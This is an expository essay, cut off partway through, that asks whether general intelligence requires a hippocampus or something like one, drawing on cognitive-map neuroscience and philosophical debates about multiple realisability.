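# Is a Hippocampus, or Anything Like It, Necessary for General Intelligence?

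## What the hippocampus does and what "necessary" could mean

The hippocampus is a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe, the part of the brain behind the temple and ear. Humans and other mammals have two, one in each hemisphere, and many other vertebrates have a counterpart. It has two known jobs. It lets an animal find its way in new places, and it stores memories of particular events. People who lose both hippocampi can no longer form lasting memories of what happens to them. Since the 1970s many neuroscientists have explained the first job, and sometimes both, by a "cognitive map", an internal representation of how places relate to one another. An animal can use this map to plan routes it has never taken.

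Some researchers suspect that general reasoning, and not just navigation, depends on this mapping system. If they are right, anything with general intelligence may need a hippocampus or something that works like one. Others hold that the same abilities can arise in very different physical systems, including computers and animals with differently organized brains. Part of the dispute is verbal, since people on either side often mean different things by "hippocampus", "general intelligence" and "necessary".

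### Where the hippocampus lies and what it connects to

Anatomists use "hippocampus" for two regions. The hippocampus proper consists of the dentate gyrus and a row of fields labelled CA, of which CA3 and CA1 matter most. Bush, Barry and Burgess (2014), in *What do grid cells contribute to place cell firing?*, place it within a larger "hippocampal formation" that also includes the subiculum, two small areas beside it, and the entorhinal cortex. An experimenter can destroy the hippocampus proper and leave the entorhinal cortex intact, so it matters whether a claim is about the hippocampus proper or the whole formation.

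The entorhinal cortex lies next to the hippocampus. Witter, Doan and colleagues (2017), in *Architecture of the Entorhinal Cortex*, describe it as the major input and output structure of the hippocampal formation and divide it into a lateral and a medial part. It also connects with the parietal, temporal and prefrontal association areas, which combine information from several senses, so the input that reaches the hippocampus is already heavily processed. According to *What Does the Anatomical Organization of the Entorhinal Cortex Tell Us?*, the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal was so struck by the size of the connection between the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus that he thought they must share a function, which he took to be smell.

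The hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex are connected in a loop. Fibres from the entorhinal cortex run to the dentate gyrus, the dentate gyrus projects to CA3, CA3 projects to CA1, and CA1 sends its output back to the entorhinal cortex, partly by way of the subiculum. Other entorhinal fibres go straight to CA3 or CA1. The hippocampus also receives input from below the cortex through a fibre bundle called the fornix.

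### From Tolman's mazes to grid cells

The idea of a cognitive map predates any recording of place cells in the hippocampus. In a 1948 article, Edward Tolman proposed that rats build something like a map of a maze. The dominant view in American psychology in the 1940s was that a rat learns a maze as a chain of responses to stimuli. Tolman pointed out that well-fed rats that wandered through a maze without a reward still learned its routes.

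His best-known evidence came from a 1946 experiment on shortcuts. Tolman and two colleagues trained 56 rats to cross a platform and follow a winding runway to food, then blocked the runway and opened a fan of 18 new paths. Of the 53 rats whose choices they reported, 19 settled on the path that led almost directly to where the food had been, and nine chose the next most popular path. The experiment went into the textbooks, but it has not held up well. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, gathered 13 published studies containing 47 experiments and found above-chance shortcutting in only 17 per cent of the experiments. Animals more often took a path next to the one they had learned. The only lamp in the original room also stood behind the food, and in later studies the human subjects who took the "shortcut" turned out to be heading for a visual cue. Stronger evidence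 for maps in the brain came later, from electrodes and from animals with brain damage.

O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, recorded from single cells in rats moving freely on a small raised platform. Of 76 cells in 23 rats, eight fired only or mainly when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing in one direction. The clearest of them fired only when the experimenter also held the rat by the shoulders, and it stopped firing when the lights went out. From this limited evidence, they proposed that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a spatial reference map. They suggested that a rat without this map would have to rely on rules such as turning left at the junction or following an odour. Later work confirmed that such cells exist and found that, in most settings, these "place cells" fire at their location whichever way the animal faces.

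John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel developed the proposal into a full theory in their 1978 book, *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. Their summary of the book (O'Keefe and Nadel, 1979) illustrates the central distinction with two balls on a billiard table. If you walk round the table, the red ball moves from the left of the blue one to its right relative to you, but neither ball moves relative to the room. A description tied to the observer's body is egocentric, and one tied to the room is allocentric. O'Keefe and Nadel assigned the allocentric framework to the hippocampus and simpler strategies, such as "go to the light" or "turn right at the corner", to other brain systems. Those systems change a little with each repetition and confuse similar items, whereas the map records a new item after a single exposure and keeps similar items separate by assigning them to different places.

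The theory was about more than navigation from the start, since O'Keefe and Nadel supposed that in humans one hemisphere maps space and the other maps meaning. Tolman's earlier idea was broader still. In *The role of the hippocampus in navigation is memory*, Eichenbaum (2017) reads him as describing a framework of relations among facts of any kind, with mazes as a convenient test. Eichenbaum argues that the hippocampus organises memories in general, including spatial ones. Researchers still dispute whether the hippocampus is specialised for space or space is only the best-studied example of what it maps, and much of the case for its role in reasoning depends on the answer.

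In 2005, May-Britt and Edvard Moser and their students found cells in the medial entorhinal cortex that fire at many locations, arranged in a regular triangular lattice, and named them grid cells. O'Keefe and the Mosers shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for discovering an "inner GPS" in the brain (Nobel Assembly, 2014).

### How the cells give a position

The comparison with GPS is only partly apt, because the brain has to work out location without satellite signals, using landmarks and the animal's own movement. It relies largely on four kinds of cell to do this.

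A place cell fires at one location, its place field, or at a few. Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, notes that fields stay stable over repeated visits and persist when landmarks are removed. The same cell takes part in the maps of many environments, so its firing alone does not identify a place. In any one environment, only 15 to 50 per cent of the main cells in the upper part of the rat hippocampus have fields. In a different room, some of these cells go silent, some silent cells start firing, and others fire in new relative positions, an effect called remapping. The pattern of firing across the whole population represents the animal's position. According to *Contextual memory engrams, and the neuromodulatory influence of the locus coeruleus*, neighbouring place cells do not necessarily have neighbouring fields, so the pattern is not laid out on the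 tissue like a paper map.

Head-direction cells act as a compass. Each fires when the animal's head points in one direction, wherever the animal is. Indoors, the cells orient by local features. If an experimenter moves a card on the wall of a familiar, otherwise symmetrical enclosure, the cells' preferred directions turn with the card, and so do place fields. Border cells and the closely related boundary vector cells fire when a wall lies at a certain distance and compass direction from the animal.

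Grid cells appear to measure distance. Their lattice persists in the dark, which suggests that they track the animal's position by path integration, adding up its own movements. A single grid cell leaves the position ambiguous because it fires at every point of its lattice. But grid cells come in groups with different spacings, and a combination of groups is far less ambiguous. On a straight track, a group that repeats every 30 centimetres and another that repeats every 40 together repeat only every 120.

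In rough outline, when a rat enters a familiar box, a visible landmark sets its compass. As the rat walks, its heading and speed shift the activity of its grid cells to match the distance covered. Small errors pile up quickly. Eichenbaum cites an experiment in which normal rats could return to their start in the dark after a path of only about two metres with one turn. Touching a wall corrects these errors. Place cells combine this information with context, such as the colour or smell of the box, so their joint activity reflects both which box the rat is in and where it is in the box.

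How much place cells depend on grid cells is less clear. After 2005, many theorists modeled a place field as the sum of several grids. But Bush and colleagues review experiments in which place fields largely survived the loss of stable grid firing. They conclude that place cells get their locations mainly from sensory information, especially about boundaries, and that grid cells contribute a measure of distance. Since the place code can largely persist without a stable grid code, the claim that "the" hippocampal code is essential is ambiguous unless it specifies which one.

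The resulting map is also patchier than the word suggests. Jeffery describes an experiment in which rats learned four identical compartments along a corridor. When the experimenters replaced the white walls of one compartment with black ones, the place cells remapped only there. She compares the possible structures to a sailor's chart, which is to scale, and the London Tube map, which mostly shows which places are next to each other. The brain's map seems to mix the two, since place fields moved about half as far as the walls when experimenters stretched a box. On Jeffery's account, it is a map because neural activity corresponds to the world well enough to support inferences, such as the shortest way from one place to another.

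### Replay

Place cells are also active during rest and sleep, when cells that fired one after another along a path fire again in the same order. This is called replay. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* reports that the replayed path moves at about 20 times the animal's speed. Replay occurs in bats as well as rodents. *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* reports recordings from six Egyptian fruit bats. Of 1,386 neurons active in flight, 990 were place cells, and many of the same neurons fired again at rest in a similar order and in a much shorter time.

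Only some replay faithfully copies recent experience. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* lists sequences that run backwards while an animal consumes a reward, sequences that favour important experiences, and sequences along paths the animal has never taken. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* reports that interfering with replay disrupts the process that makes new memories last, so replay has some function in memory. Researchers who connect the hippocampus with reasoning are interested in the untravelled paths, since these look like something an animal could use to plan. But Jeffery writes that it is still unclear whether the brain uses the connections that show up in replay to plan, or whether replay just reflects what the animal has recently done.

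### Two senses of general intelligence

In psychology, "general intelligence" has a statistical meaning. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common, such as vocabulary and the mental rotation of shapes. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single general factor, now written *g*, to explain this. *g* summarises differences among the people who took the tests. It is not a thing in the head, and a person's score on it has meaning only relative to a comparison group. Fluid intelligence, or *gf*, is the ability to reason about new problems where prior knowledge gives little help, such as completing a pattern of abstract figures. It correlates almost perfectly with *g*, and researchers often measure one in place of the other.

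Outside human testing, general intelligence usually means the ability to reason, learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. This definition doesn't require a population of test-takers, and it applies to a crow or a computer program as readily as to a person. But it is vaguer, because nobody has settled how many kinds of task are enough.

The same person can rate differently on the two senses of general intelligence. A man who solved abstract puzzles as well as ever but forgot each day's training by the next morning would have a normal *gf* score, but he would struggle to learn a new trade, which counts against him in the broader sense. A typical *gf* item takes minutes and keeps everything relevant on the page, so it requires little storage of new events. Even if the hippocampus proved unnecessary for *gf*, it might therefore still be necessary for broad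 competence, which includes the ability to learn.

### Four readings of the claim

On the most literal reading, general intelligence would require the organ itself, a hippocampus made of neurons and wired roughly as it is in mammals. A single generally intelligent being without one, whether a patient, a member of another species or a machine, would refute this.

A second version of the claim is that general intelligence requires units that fire like place cells and grid cells, but not a hippocampus itself. If a careful search of a generally intelligent system found no such units, that would count against this version. How strongly would depend on how likely the search was to miss them.

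Those who care about the format of knowledge make a weaker claim, that general intelligence requires a map-like representation, in which items have positions relative to one another and the system can read off relations it was never taught. Generally intelligent reasoning that ran entirely on some other format would refute this claim. *Memory Structure and Cognitive Maps* (2022), a chapter on how memory organises information, describes two candidates for such a format. One is a space of associations in which things cluster by similarity, as a speaker's knowledge of phrases might. The other is a causal network, which records what depends on what and shows where to intervene. But if any structured set of relations counts as a map, a causal network is a map too, and the claim becomes almost impossible to refute because it excludes almost nothing. The claim is worth testing only if "map" is defined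 so that some real system could fail to qualify.

On the weakest reading of "necessary," only the function is required. A general intelligence must have some mechanism for storing new experience quickly and relating it to what it has already stored, whatever that mechanism is made of. A system that handled many kinds of unfamiliar problems without any such mechanism would refute this. This claim, too, is partly true by definition. If general intelligence includes learning, it requires some storage of new experience, and the open questions are how fast the storage must be and how long it must last.

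Evidence against one reading may not count against the others. A capable computer has no hippocampal tissue, which counts against the organ reading, but it may still contain grid-like units or a fast memory.

### What a test of necessity can show

An ingredient is necessary for general intelligence if no system can have general intelligence without it. One sound counterexample refutes a claim of necessity. Finding intelligence and the ingredient together in many cases does not prove the claim, because some untried system might manage without the ingredient. Showing that the ingredient is sufficient does not prove it either. For example, Piccinini (2026) proves in *Allocentric Navigation is Computationally Universal* that idealised systems which navigate by allocentric maps can compute anything a computer program can, but this does not settle whether a system without such maps could do the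 same.

Recordings of neural activity also can't show whether a structure is necessary. Eichenbaum notes that the hippocampus is active during several navigational strategies, including some that survive its removal. To test necessity, experimenters have to remove or silence the structure, and even then they have to interpret the result carefully.

Packard and McGaugh's 1996 maze experiment shows why. They trained rats to run up the stem of a T-shaped maze and turn left to reach food on the west side, then rotated the maze 180 degrees. A rat that had learned the food's location should now turn right, towards the west, while one that had learned the movement should turn left again. After a week of training the rats turned right, and this depended on the hippocampus. After another week they turned left, and this depended on the striatum, a structure involved in habits. The maze and the reward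 had not changed, so whether the rats needed a hippocampus depended on how they were solving the problem at the time. When an animal fails a task after losing a structure, the structure was supporting the method the animal used, but another method may still exist.

Success after removal can also mislead. Rats with hippocampal damage can learn to swim to a hidden platform if they always follow the same route, but unlike intact rats, they cannot then reach it by new routes. An experimenter who tested only the practised route would miss that the rats had lost the ability that mattered, which was to use what they had learned flexibly. The effects of hippocampal damage also differ between species. In one comparison, it impaired path integration in rats but not in humans.

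If an ability survives the removal of a structure, that shows only that the ability doesn't require that structure. If some hippocampal tissue remains, that tissue may support the ability. If the hippocampus is gone but the entorhinal cortex remains, the patient may still have grid cells, so the case does not refute the cell-code reading. Other parts of the brain may also take over a lost function, particularly when the damage comes early in life. This compensation counts against the organ reading, because the brain managed without the organ, but not against the functional reading, because the brain still performed the function.

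Timing also matters because a structure can be needed to acquire an ability but not to use it afterward. Someone who loses both hippocampi at fifty has already learned language, arithmetic and ways of solving problems. If that person still reasons well, the hippocampus is not needed to use those skills. Finding out whether anyone can acquire them without it requires studying people whose hippocampi were damaged at birth or in early childhood.

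## Philosophical arguments about whether different physical systems can have the same abilities

Studies of patients can show whether humans need a hippocampus, but not whether an octopus or a computer needs one, and a claim about general intelligence as such covers both. Since the 1960s philosophers have debated "multiple realisability", the thesis that different kinds of physical mechanism can produce the same mental capacity. If general intelligence is multiply realisable, the claim that it requires the organ itself is doubtful, but claims that it requires only a cell code, a map-like format or a function may still be true.

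### The argument of Putnam and Fodor

Hilary Putnam aimed his original argument at the identity theory of mind, which holds that each type of mental state is a type of brain state, just as the temperature of a gas is the average kinetic energy of its molecules. According to *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975; first published in 1967), identifying pain with a brain state would require finding one physical-chemical state that a mammal, a reptile and an octopus can all be in, that no creature incapable of pain could be in, and that any extraterrestrial that feels pain must be in.

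Putnam conceded that the same physical state might underlie a mental state in very different species. Octopuses and mammals evolved their eyes separately, from different kinds of cell, and ended up with almost the same structure. But the identity theory requires a match like this for every mental state they share. If even one, such as hunger, has a different physical basis in an octopus than in a mammal, the theory is false, and Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that we could find one.

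*Multiple Realizability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the argument with two premises. The first is that some mental kinds can have distinct physical kinds as their basis. The second is that a mental kind that can have several physical bases is not identical to any one of them. It follows that some mental kinds are not identical to any one physical kind. The argument is valid, so many critics have attacked the first premise.

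Someone who thinks general intelligence requires a hippocampus can accept Putnam's conclusion, because intelligence could require hippocampal activity without being identical to it. A waiter's corkscrew has one hinged lever and a winged corkscrew has two, yet both work by driving a screw into the cork. Physically diverse intelligent systems might likewise share one indispensable part. Putnam's argument counts against the need for a hippocampus only if some intelligent systems differ in that part. Octopuses, which have no hippocampus, would be such a case if they are generally intelligent, and only comparing species can settle that. Two-pronged cork pullers have no screw, so a screw is necessary for a corkscrew but not for getting corks out of bottles. Much of the dispute about the hippocampus similarly depends on whether "general intelligence" refers to a way of working or a result.

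Putnam proposed that a hungry human and a hungry octopus share a functional state, which he described with a machine table. For every combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of each next state and each movement. The table doesn't specify what the internal states are made of, so any two systems whose states follow the same table have the same functional organisation. Putnam argued that the way people attribute mental states supports this view. People call an animal thirsty only if it tends to seek out drink and stops once it has had enough, so all thirsty animals have at least roughly similar functional organisation. There is no comparable reason to expect their chemistry to be similar.

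The resulting theory, functionalism, defines a mental state by its causes and effects, including its effects on other internal states, whereas behaviourism considers only how a system is disposed to behave. Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism* that behaviourists would therefore attribute mental states to some systems that functionalists would exclude. A functionalist would most naturally adopt the functional reading of the hippocampal claim, but it is hard to decide how much of what the hippocampus does counts as part of its function.

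Jerry Fodor extended the argument from mental states to scientific laws. His example in *Special Sciences* (1974) is Gresham's law, the economic generalisation that bad money drives out good. Reducing an economic law of the form "S1 brings about S2" to physics requires a physical kind that matches S1 by law, another that matches S2 by law, and a physical law that connects the two. Fodor accepted that every monetary exchange is a physical event. But some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some a signature on a cheque. The physical counterpart of "monetary exchange" would be an open-ended list covering every form of money that could exist, and such a list is very unlikely to appear in any physical law. Fodor expected psychology to relate to neurology in the same way, especially since there could be automata to which psychological terms apply and neurological terms do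 not.

"Learning from a single exposure", like "monetary exchange", may be a term for events that have little in common physically. One generalisation about learning could cover both a rat remembering where it once found food and a computer writing a record to disk. If the laws of intelligence use such terms, they concern what the hippocampus accomplishes, not its tissue.

Fodor's argument has less force against the cell-code reading, which does not require biological tissue. A unit in an artificial network could also respond at the points of a triangular lattice. Putnam's 1988 argument against his own functionalism is a stronger challenge to this reading. He held that systems in different computational states can have the same kind of mental state. If so, two thinkers could share an ability but differ in code and format as well as in material.

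David Lewis answered Putnam in 1969 by observing that identity claims hold within a domain. Two people who give different winning lottery numbers do not contradict each other if one means this week's draw and the other means last week's. Likewise, pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Humans might also need a hippocampus for some part of intelligence, given the way their brains develop, while other systems have the same ability without one. A claim about every possible intelligence can't be defended this way, because it isn't limited to a domain.

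### Coarse minds and fine brains

In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997, developed in a 1999 journal version), Bechtel and Mundale argue that Putnam's examples look persuasive because he compares minds loosely and brains strictly. He counts humans and octopuses as sharing hunger because both look for food, ignoring which foods they want, how they search and under what conditions. But he counts their brains as different because of anatomical detail. Bechtel and Mundale expect that most of the mismatch would disappear if he applied one standard to both. Under a strict standard, human and octopus hunger are different states with different neural bases, while under a loose one they are the same state, and researchers can group the corresponding brain activity together too.

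They support this by pointing to how neuroscientists work. Korbinian Brodmann, whose early twentieth-century map of the human cortex has 47 areas, studied 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave corresponding areas the same numbers across species. Researchers who study human vision work mainly on macaques. Brain-imaging teams average activity across people whose brains differ in shape and still get clear results. None of this would work well if each species, or each person, performed the same mental function in a different way.

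Sungsu Kim's *Testing Multiple Realizability* identifies a gap in the evidence. Brodmann's areas correspond across mammals because mammals inherited them from a common ancestor. Inherited similarity is no evidence about whether a different structure could do the same job, because no different structure evolved in those lineages. The relevant evidence comes from brain traits that evolved independently. This matters for the hippocampus because most of what is known about it comes from rats, mice, monkeys and humans. Rats and humans would both have inherited a hippocampus from their common ancestor whether or not intelligence requires one.

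Bechtel and Mundale's objection also works against the organ reading. General intelligence in the broad sense is a coarse category that leaves out how quickly a system thinks, what mistakes it makes and what remembering is like for it. A hippocampus, with its dentate gyrus, CA3 and CA1, is a very specific mechanism. The claim that general intelligence requires a hippocampus pairs a coarse description of the mind with a fine description of the brain, which is the mismatch that Bechtel and Mundale criticize in Putnam. At the same level of detail, general intelligence goes with a coarsely described mechanism, such as "something that stores new experience quickly and relates it to old". The specific organ would go with a specifically human style of intelligence. On this view, the functional reading fits general intelligence best, and the format reading falls between the functional and organ readings.

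### What counts as a different mechanism

In 2000 Lawrence Shapiro asked what makes two mechanisms different. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates his dilemma with two waiter's corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium. Both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork, and nothing else about them matters to the task, so the two corkscrews remove corks in the same way. If two devices do differ in properties that matter to their task, Shapiro argued, few or no laws will be true of both. Every mousetrap can catch mice, and both camera eyes and compound eyes enable an animal to see, but he called such generalisations "numbingly dull". On this argument, a supposed case of multiple realisation is either a single mechanism in two materials or two mechanisms with too little in common to form one scientific kind.

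Suppose an engineer builds an electronic memory for a generally intelligent machine. The memory stores each event separately after one exposure, recovers the whole event from a fragment and links events that share an element. Many theorists credit the hippocampus with these properties, so the difference between silicon and neurons would be like the difference between a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one. Shapiro would deny that this is multiple realisation, but the machine still has no hippocampal tissue, so the organ reading would be false. The example is consistent with the functional reading, and also with the format reading if the links form a map.

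Alternatively, the engineer's machine might keep a complete transcript of its past and search it from end to end to answer each question. Shapiro could then say that its memory and the hippocampus belong to different kinds, and that "both remember what happened" is a dull truth. But if the machine could reason, learn and solve problems as widely as a person, it would still refute the organ reading. If it contained neither place-like units nor a map, it would also count against the cell-code and format readings. A defender of the necessity claim would have to say that the machine's intelligence is also of a different kind, which would narrow the claim to the less surprising thesis that *human-like* intelligence requires a hippocampus.

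Other philosophers reject the dilemma. Rosenberg (2001) argued that Shapiro overlooked the source of multiple realisation in nature. Natural selection favours structures for what they do, regardless of how they do it, so it often produces mechanisms with different causal properties but the same useful effect. Kenneth Aizawa described cases in which one difference offsets another. A long thick wire and a short thin one can have exactly the same electrical resistance, although length and thickness both affect resistance. Similarly, two memory systems could reach the same storage performance, one with many imprecise units and the other with fewer precise ones.

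Thomas Polger and Shapiro later drew up a test for real cases. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Polger and Shapiro set four conditions. With psychology and neuroscience as the two sciences that classify the systems, the conditions run as follows:

1. Psychology puts the two systems in the same kind.
2. Neuroscience puts them in different kinds.
3. The features by which neuroscience separates them are among the features that lead psychology to group them together.
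4. The difference that neuroscience finds is distinct from the variation that psychology already finds among members of the kind.

Two corkscrews with different coloured handles fail the third condition, because colour plays no part in removing corks. Two with handles of slightly different length fail the fourth, because that is only an individual difference. Levin (2016), in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, explains that a waiter's corkscrew and a double-lever one pass, because they apply the pulling force in different ways and that force is part of what makes each a corkscrew. The test does not always give a stable answer. Polger and Shapiro denied in 2012 that camera eyes and compound eyes are a genuine case of multiple realization, but they accept it in the 2016 book.

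Experimenters redirected visual input in developing ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could see. Many philosophers concluded that different neural structures can perform the same function. Polger and Shapiro reply that the rewired ferrets did worse than normal ones on visual discrimination, and that they saw well only to the extent that their auditory cortex had reorganised to resemble visual cortex. If a child loses both hippocampi but develops normal intelligence, we would likewise need to know whether the child's memory and reasoning match those of other children, and whether the tissue that took over has come to work like a hippocampus. If it has, the hippocampus itself is not necessary for general intelligence, but its cell code may be.

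Philosophers dispute whether memory is multiply realisable. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists it as a probable example. Polger and Shapiro prefer to divide memory into distinct abilities that different animals have in different combinations. John Bickle, a philosopher who favours reducing mind to brain, claims that memory has a common molecular basis across species. Fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use the same chain of signalling molecules to turn short-term memories into lasting ones, and when experimenters altered a single protein in the chain, the animals had intact short-term memory but could not form long-term memories. Aizawa replies that the proteins themselves vary between species. Flies and sea slugs have no hippocampus, so even if Bickle is right, the basis their memories share with a mouse's is inside cells, not in that organ.

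Levin accepts most of the criticism of Putnam but doubts that it works for machines. Polger and Shapiro say that it begs the question to assume that a machine psychologically like us would have parts relevantly different from a brain's. Levin replies that if electronic circuits can count as relevantly similar to neurons, the standard of similarity is so loose that the case looks like multiple realisation after all. For the hippocampus, the dispute is then about whether to call an electronic memory "a hippocampus", and the answer makes no difference to what the machine can do.

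### Functions that may need a brain

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that functionalism permits minds in far fewer materials than Putnam supposed. In a thought experiment Pylyshyn described in 1980, chips with the same inputs and outputs replace a person's neurons one by one, and the person goes on talking as before. Cao objects that a neuron's inputs and outputs include much more than all-or-nothing electrical pulses. Individual branches of a neuron can release transmitter without the whole cell firing. Nitric oxide, a gas, acts on cells without passing through a synapse. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals, and support cells called astrocytes regulate the connections between neurons. A neuron also changes as it works, so a replacement would have to reproduce its future responses as well as its present ones.

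A computer could in principle simulate all this, but Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. A full simulation may therefore be impossible in the time and space available. On this argument, if a mental function includes everything that neurons do, few things other than a living brain could perform it.

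Cao's argument could help defend the claim that the hippocampus itself is necessary if intelligence required everything the organ does, including its chemistry. That premise is poorly supported. Solving unfamiliar problems requires storing, combining and comparing information, and nobody has shown that this takes nitric oxide. Cao does not claim that it does. Her reservations are about the whole collection of states that make up a mental life, and she is agnostic or even optimistic about alternative mechanisms for very specific capacities tested under restricted conditions. General intelligence is far broader than those capacities, but it requires much less than a duplicate of a human mind.

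She also warns against a bad argument on the other side, that problem solving must be multiply realisable because an answer is the same whether someone speaks it or a screen displays it. This shows only that the output can take many forms, and the process that produces it might still have to be of one kind. Her warning is fair if the question is whether a machine thinks as humans do, but it matters less if the question is whether the machine can solve the problems.

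Cao sets consciousness aside, but John Searle and Anil Seth, the best-known defenders of the view that biology matters to the mind, focus mainly on it. Searle held that consciousness, and the understanding he tied to it, depend on causal powers of the brain that a computer program alone cannot supply. Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Even if both are right, an unconscious machine could still reason, learn and solve unfamiliar problems, so their views do not by themselves settle what intelligence requires.

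### Organisation without biology

Fodor thought that inner organisation is essential to intelligence and that the material a system is made of is irrelevant. In 1988 he and Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple interconnected units. They began from the systematicity of thought, by which they meant that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They believed that animals show the same pattern with simpler relations.

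Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" contain the same parts in different roles, and mental processes operate on the arrangement, so a mind that can build one thought can build the other. In their view, a simple network offers no such explanation. It might have one unit for each thought, and an engineer could just as easily leave one of the units out. They granted that a network could be trained to handle both sentences, but objected that nothing in the design guarantees that a network with one ability has the other, whereas in people the two always occur together. If the designer supplies structured representations and rules that operate on them, they argued, the network implements a symbol system and no longer offers a rival theory.

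Critics replied that a network can represent parts and roles in overlapping patterns of activity, which gives it structure without strings of symbols. They also questioned whether human thought is as systematic as Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed. If Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument succeeds, it supports a claim about format, that every intelligent system needs representations with recombinable parts. It does not support the organ reading or the cell-code reading, since they treated the brain as one possible piece of hardware.

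Whether a map is the right kind of format is a separate question. A map that can show the church north of the mill can also show the mill north of the church with the same two symbols, so maps represent spatial relations systematically. It is much less obvious how a map would represent "not", "if" or "every". Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed a language-like code, and if only such a code is adequate, the map-like reading is false. Piccinini's proof about map-based navigators is partly a reply to them.

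In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block defended psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be intelligent and the other not. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Before attacking the idea, Block improved it by replacing the fallible judge with a capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

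Block's counterexample is an imaginary machine with a gigantic look-up table. A conversation of limited length can consist of only finitely many sequences of typed characters, and the machine's programmers have listed every sequence that makes a sensible conversation. When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines and types the fourth. It never says anything foolish, but it does no reasoning about the topic. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

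No one could build Block's lookup-table machine. If each of 1,000 characters allowed only two sensible continuations, the table would need 2 to the power of 1,000 entries, or about 10 to the power of 301, while the observable universe contains roughly 10 to the power of 80 atoms. It was enough for Block that the machine is possible in principle, because he wanted to refute a definition. But Cao regards its physical impossibility as a sign that function constrains mechanism more tightly than the thought experiment suggests. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its use of language rather than its inner process.

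Block distinguished psychologism from a preference for humans. He imagined Martians who publish in our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours, as if a designer had made different engineering choices. He wrote that calling them unintelligent for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". Block therefore holds that more than one way of processing information counts as intelligence, though not every way does. A hippocampus would be one engineering choice among several unless someone gave a further argument that all the alternatives fail.

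The look-up machine has no place cells and no map. If sensible conversation were enough for intelligence, the machine would show that intelligence is possible in principle without either. Block concludes that the machine is not intelligent, which removes it as a counterexample. Anyone who offers a mapless system as proof that maps are unnecessary therefore has to show that the system reasons and does not just retrieve. The functional reading is harder to test with this machine, because the machine must keep a record of the conversation so far to find its next line. That record gives it the fast storage the functional reading requires, but it relates the record to its table only by exact matching.

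The size of Block's lookup table limits how far his worry extends to real systems. No physical object could hold a complete list of answers, so a patient or computer that solves a wide range of problems nobody prepared it for cannot be working from one. Good performance on enough new problems is therefore strong evidence that the system's processing generalises, but much weaker evidence about whether that processing uses a map, a language-like code or something else.

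## Models and proofs that a map of places can serve as a general memory

Most of what people remember and reason about is not a place. A map can still help to store it if positions on the map serve as labels, since a label, like a cloakroom ticket, need not resemble what it stands for. Neuroscientists have built theories of memory on this idea, and Piccinini's proofs extend it to computation in general. Both explain how an organ for navigation could support thought in general. Whether thought could do without such an organ is a harder question, and the proofs bear on it more than they first appear to.

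### Places as labels

Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed in 1986 that the hippocampus holds an index to memories whose contents stay elsewhere. The theory's central assumption, according to the entry *hippocampal memory indexing theory* in Loterre, a database of scientific terms, is that a memory trace is a hippocampal representation of activities that occurred together in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet.

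If you eat an orange on a ferry while a friend tells you some news, the smell, the view, the voice and the news each activate a different part of the neocortex. A small group of hippocampal cells that is active at the same moment strengthens its connections with all of those parts. Months later, the smell of an orange reactivates one part of that cortical pattern, which reactivates the hippocampal group, which brings back the rest. Any group of hippocampal cells can do this, even if it encodes nothing about oranges or ferries, as long as it differs from the groups for other events and connects to the right parts of the cortex.

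An index can use any kind of label, but a very old mnemonic technique suggests that places make unusually good ones. In the method of loci, or "memory palace", a memory athlete memorizes the order of a shuffled pack of cards by imagining a walk through a familiar building and leaving each card at a landmark. To recall the order, the athlete imagines the same walk and collects the cards. This adds to the work, because the athlete has to remember which card went with which landmark as well as the cards themselves, yet it allows accurate recall after a single pass. The technique shows that people can use spatial memory for material that has nothing to do with space, but it leaves open whether memory works this way when people aren't deliberately using the technique.

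### A fixed scaffold for arbitrary contents

The hippocampal circuit supports both navigation and memory for events, and it isn't obvious why. In *Episodic and associative memory from spatial scaffolds in the hippocampus*, Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) argue that its structure suits both equally well, rather than being best suited to space and also storing events, or best suited to events and using positions to index them. They also argue that grid cells are as essential for non-spatial memories as for spatial ones. Their evidence is a network model, Vector-HaSH, which they built from the known and inferred wiring of the region.

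The model has grid cells, hippocampal cells, and cells that carry the content of experience from the neocortex. The connections from grid cells to hippocampal cells are random and never change. The connections back to grid cells change during an early learning phase and then stay fixed. Grid cells and hippocampal cells together form a scaffold. Only the connections between hippocampal cells and content cells keep changing as the model stores new items.

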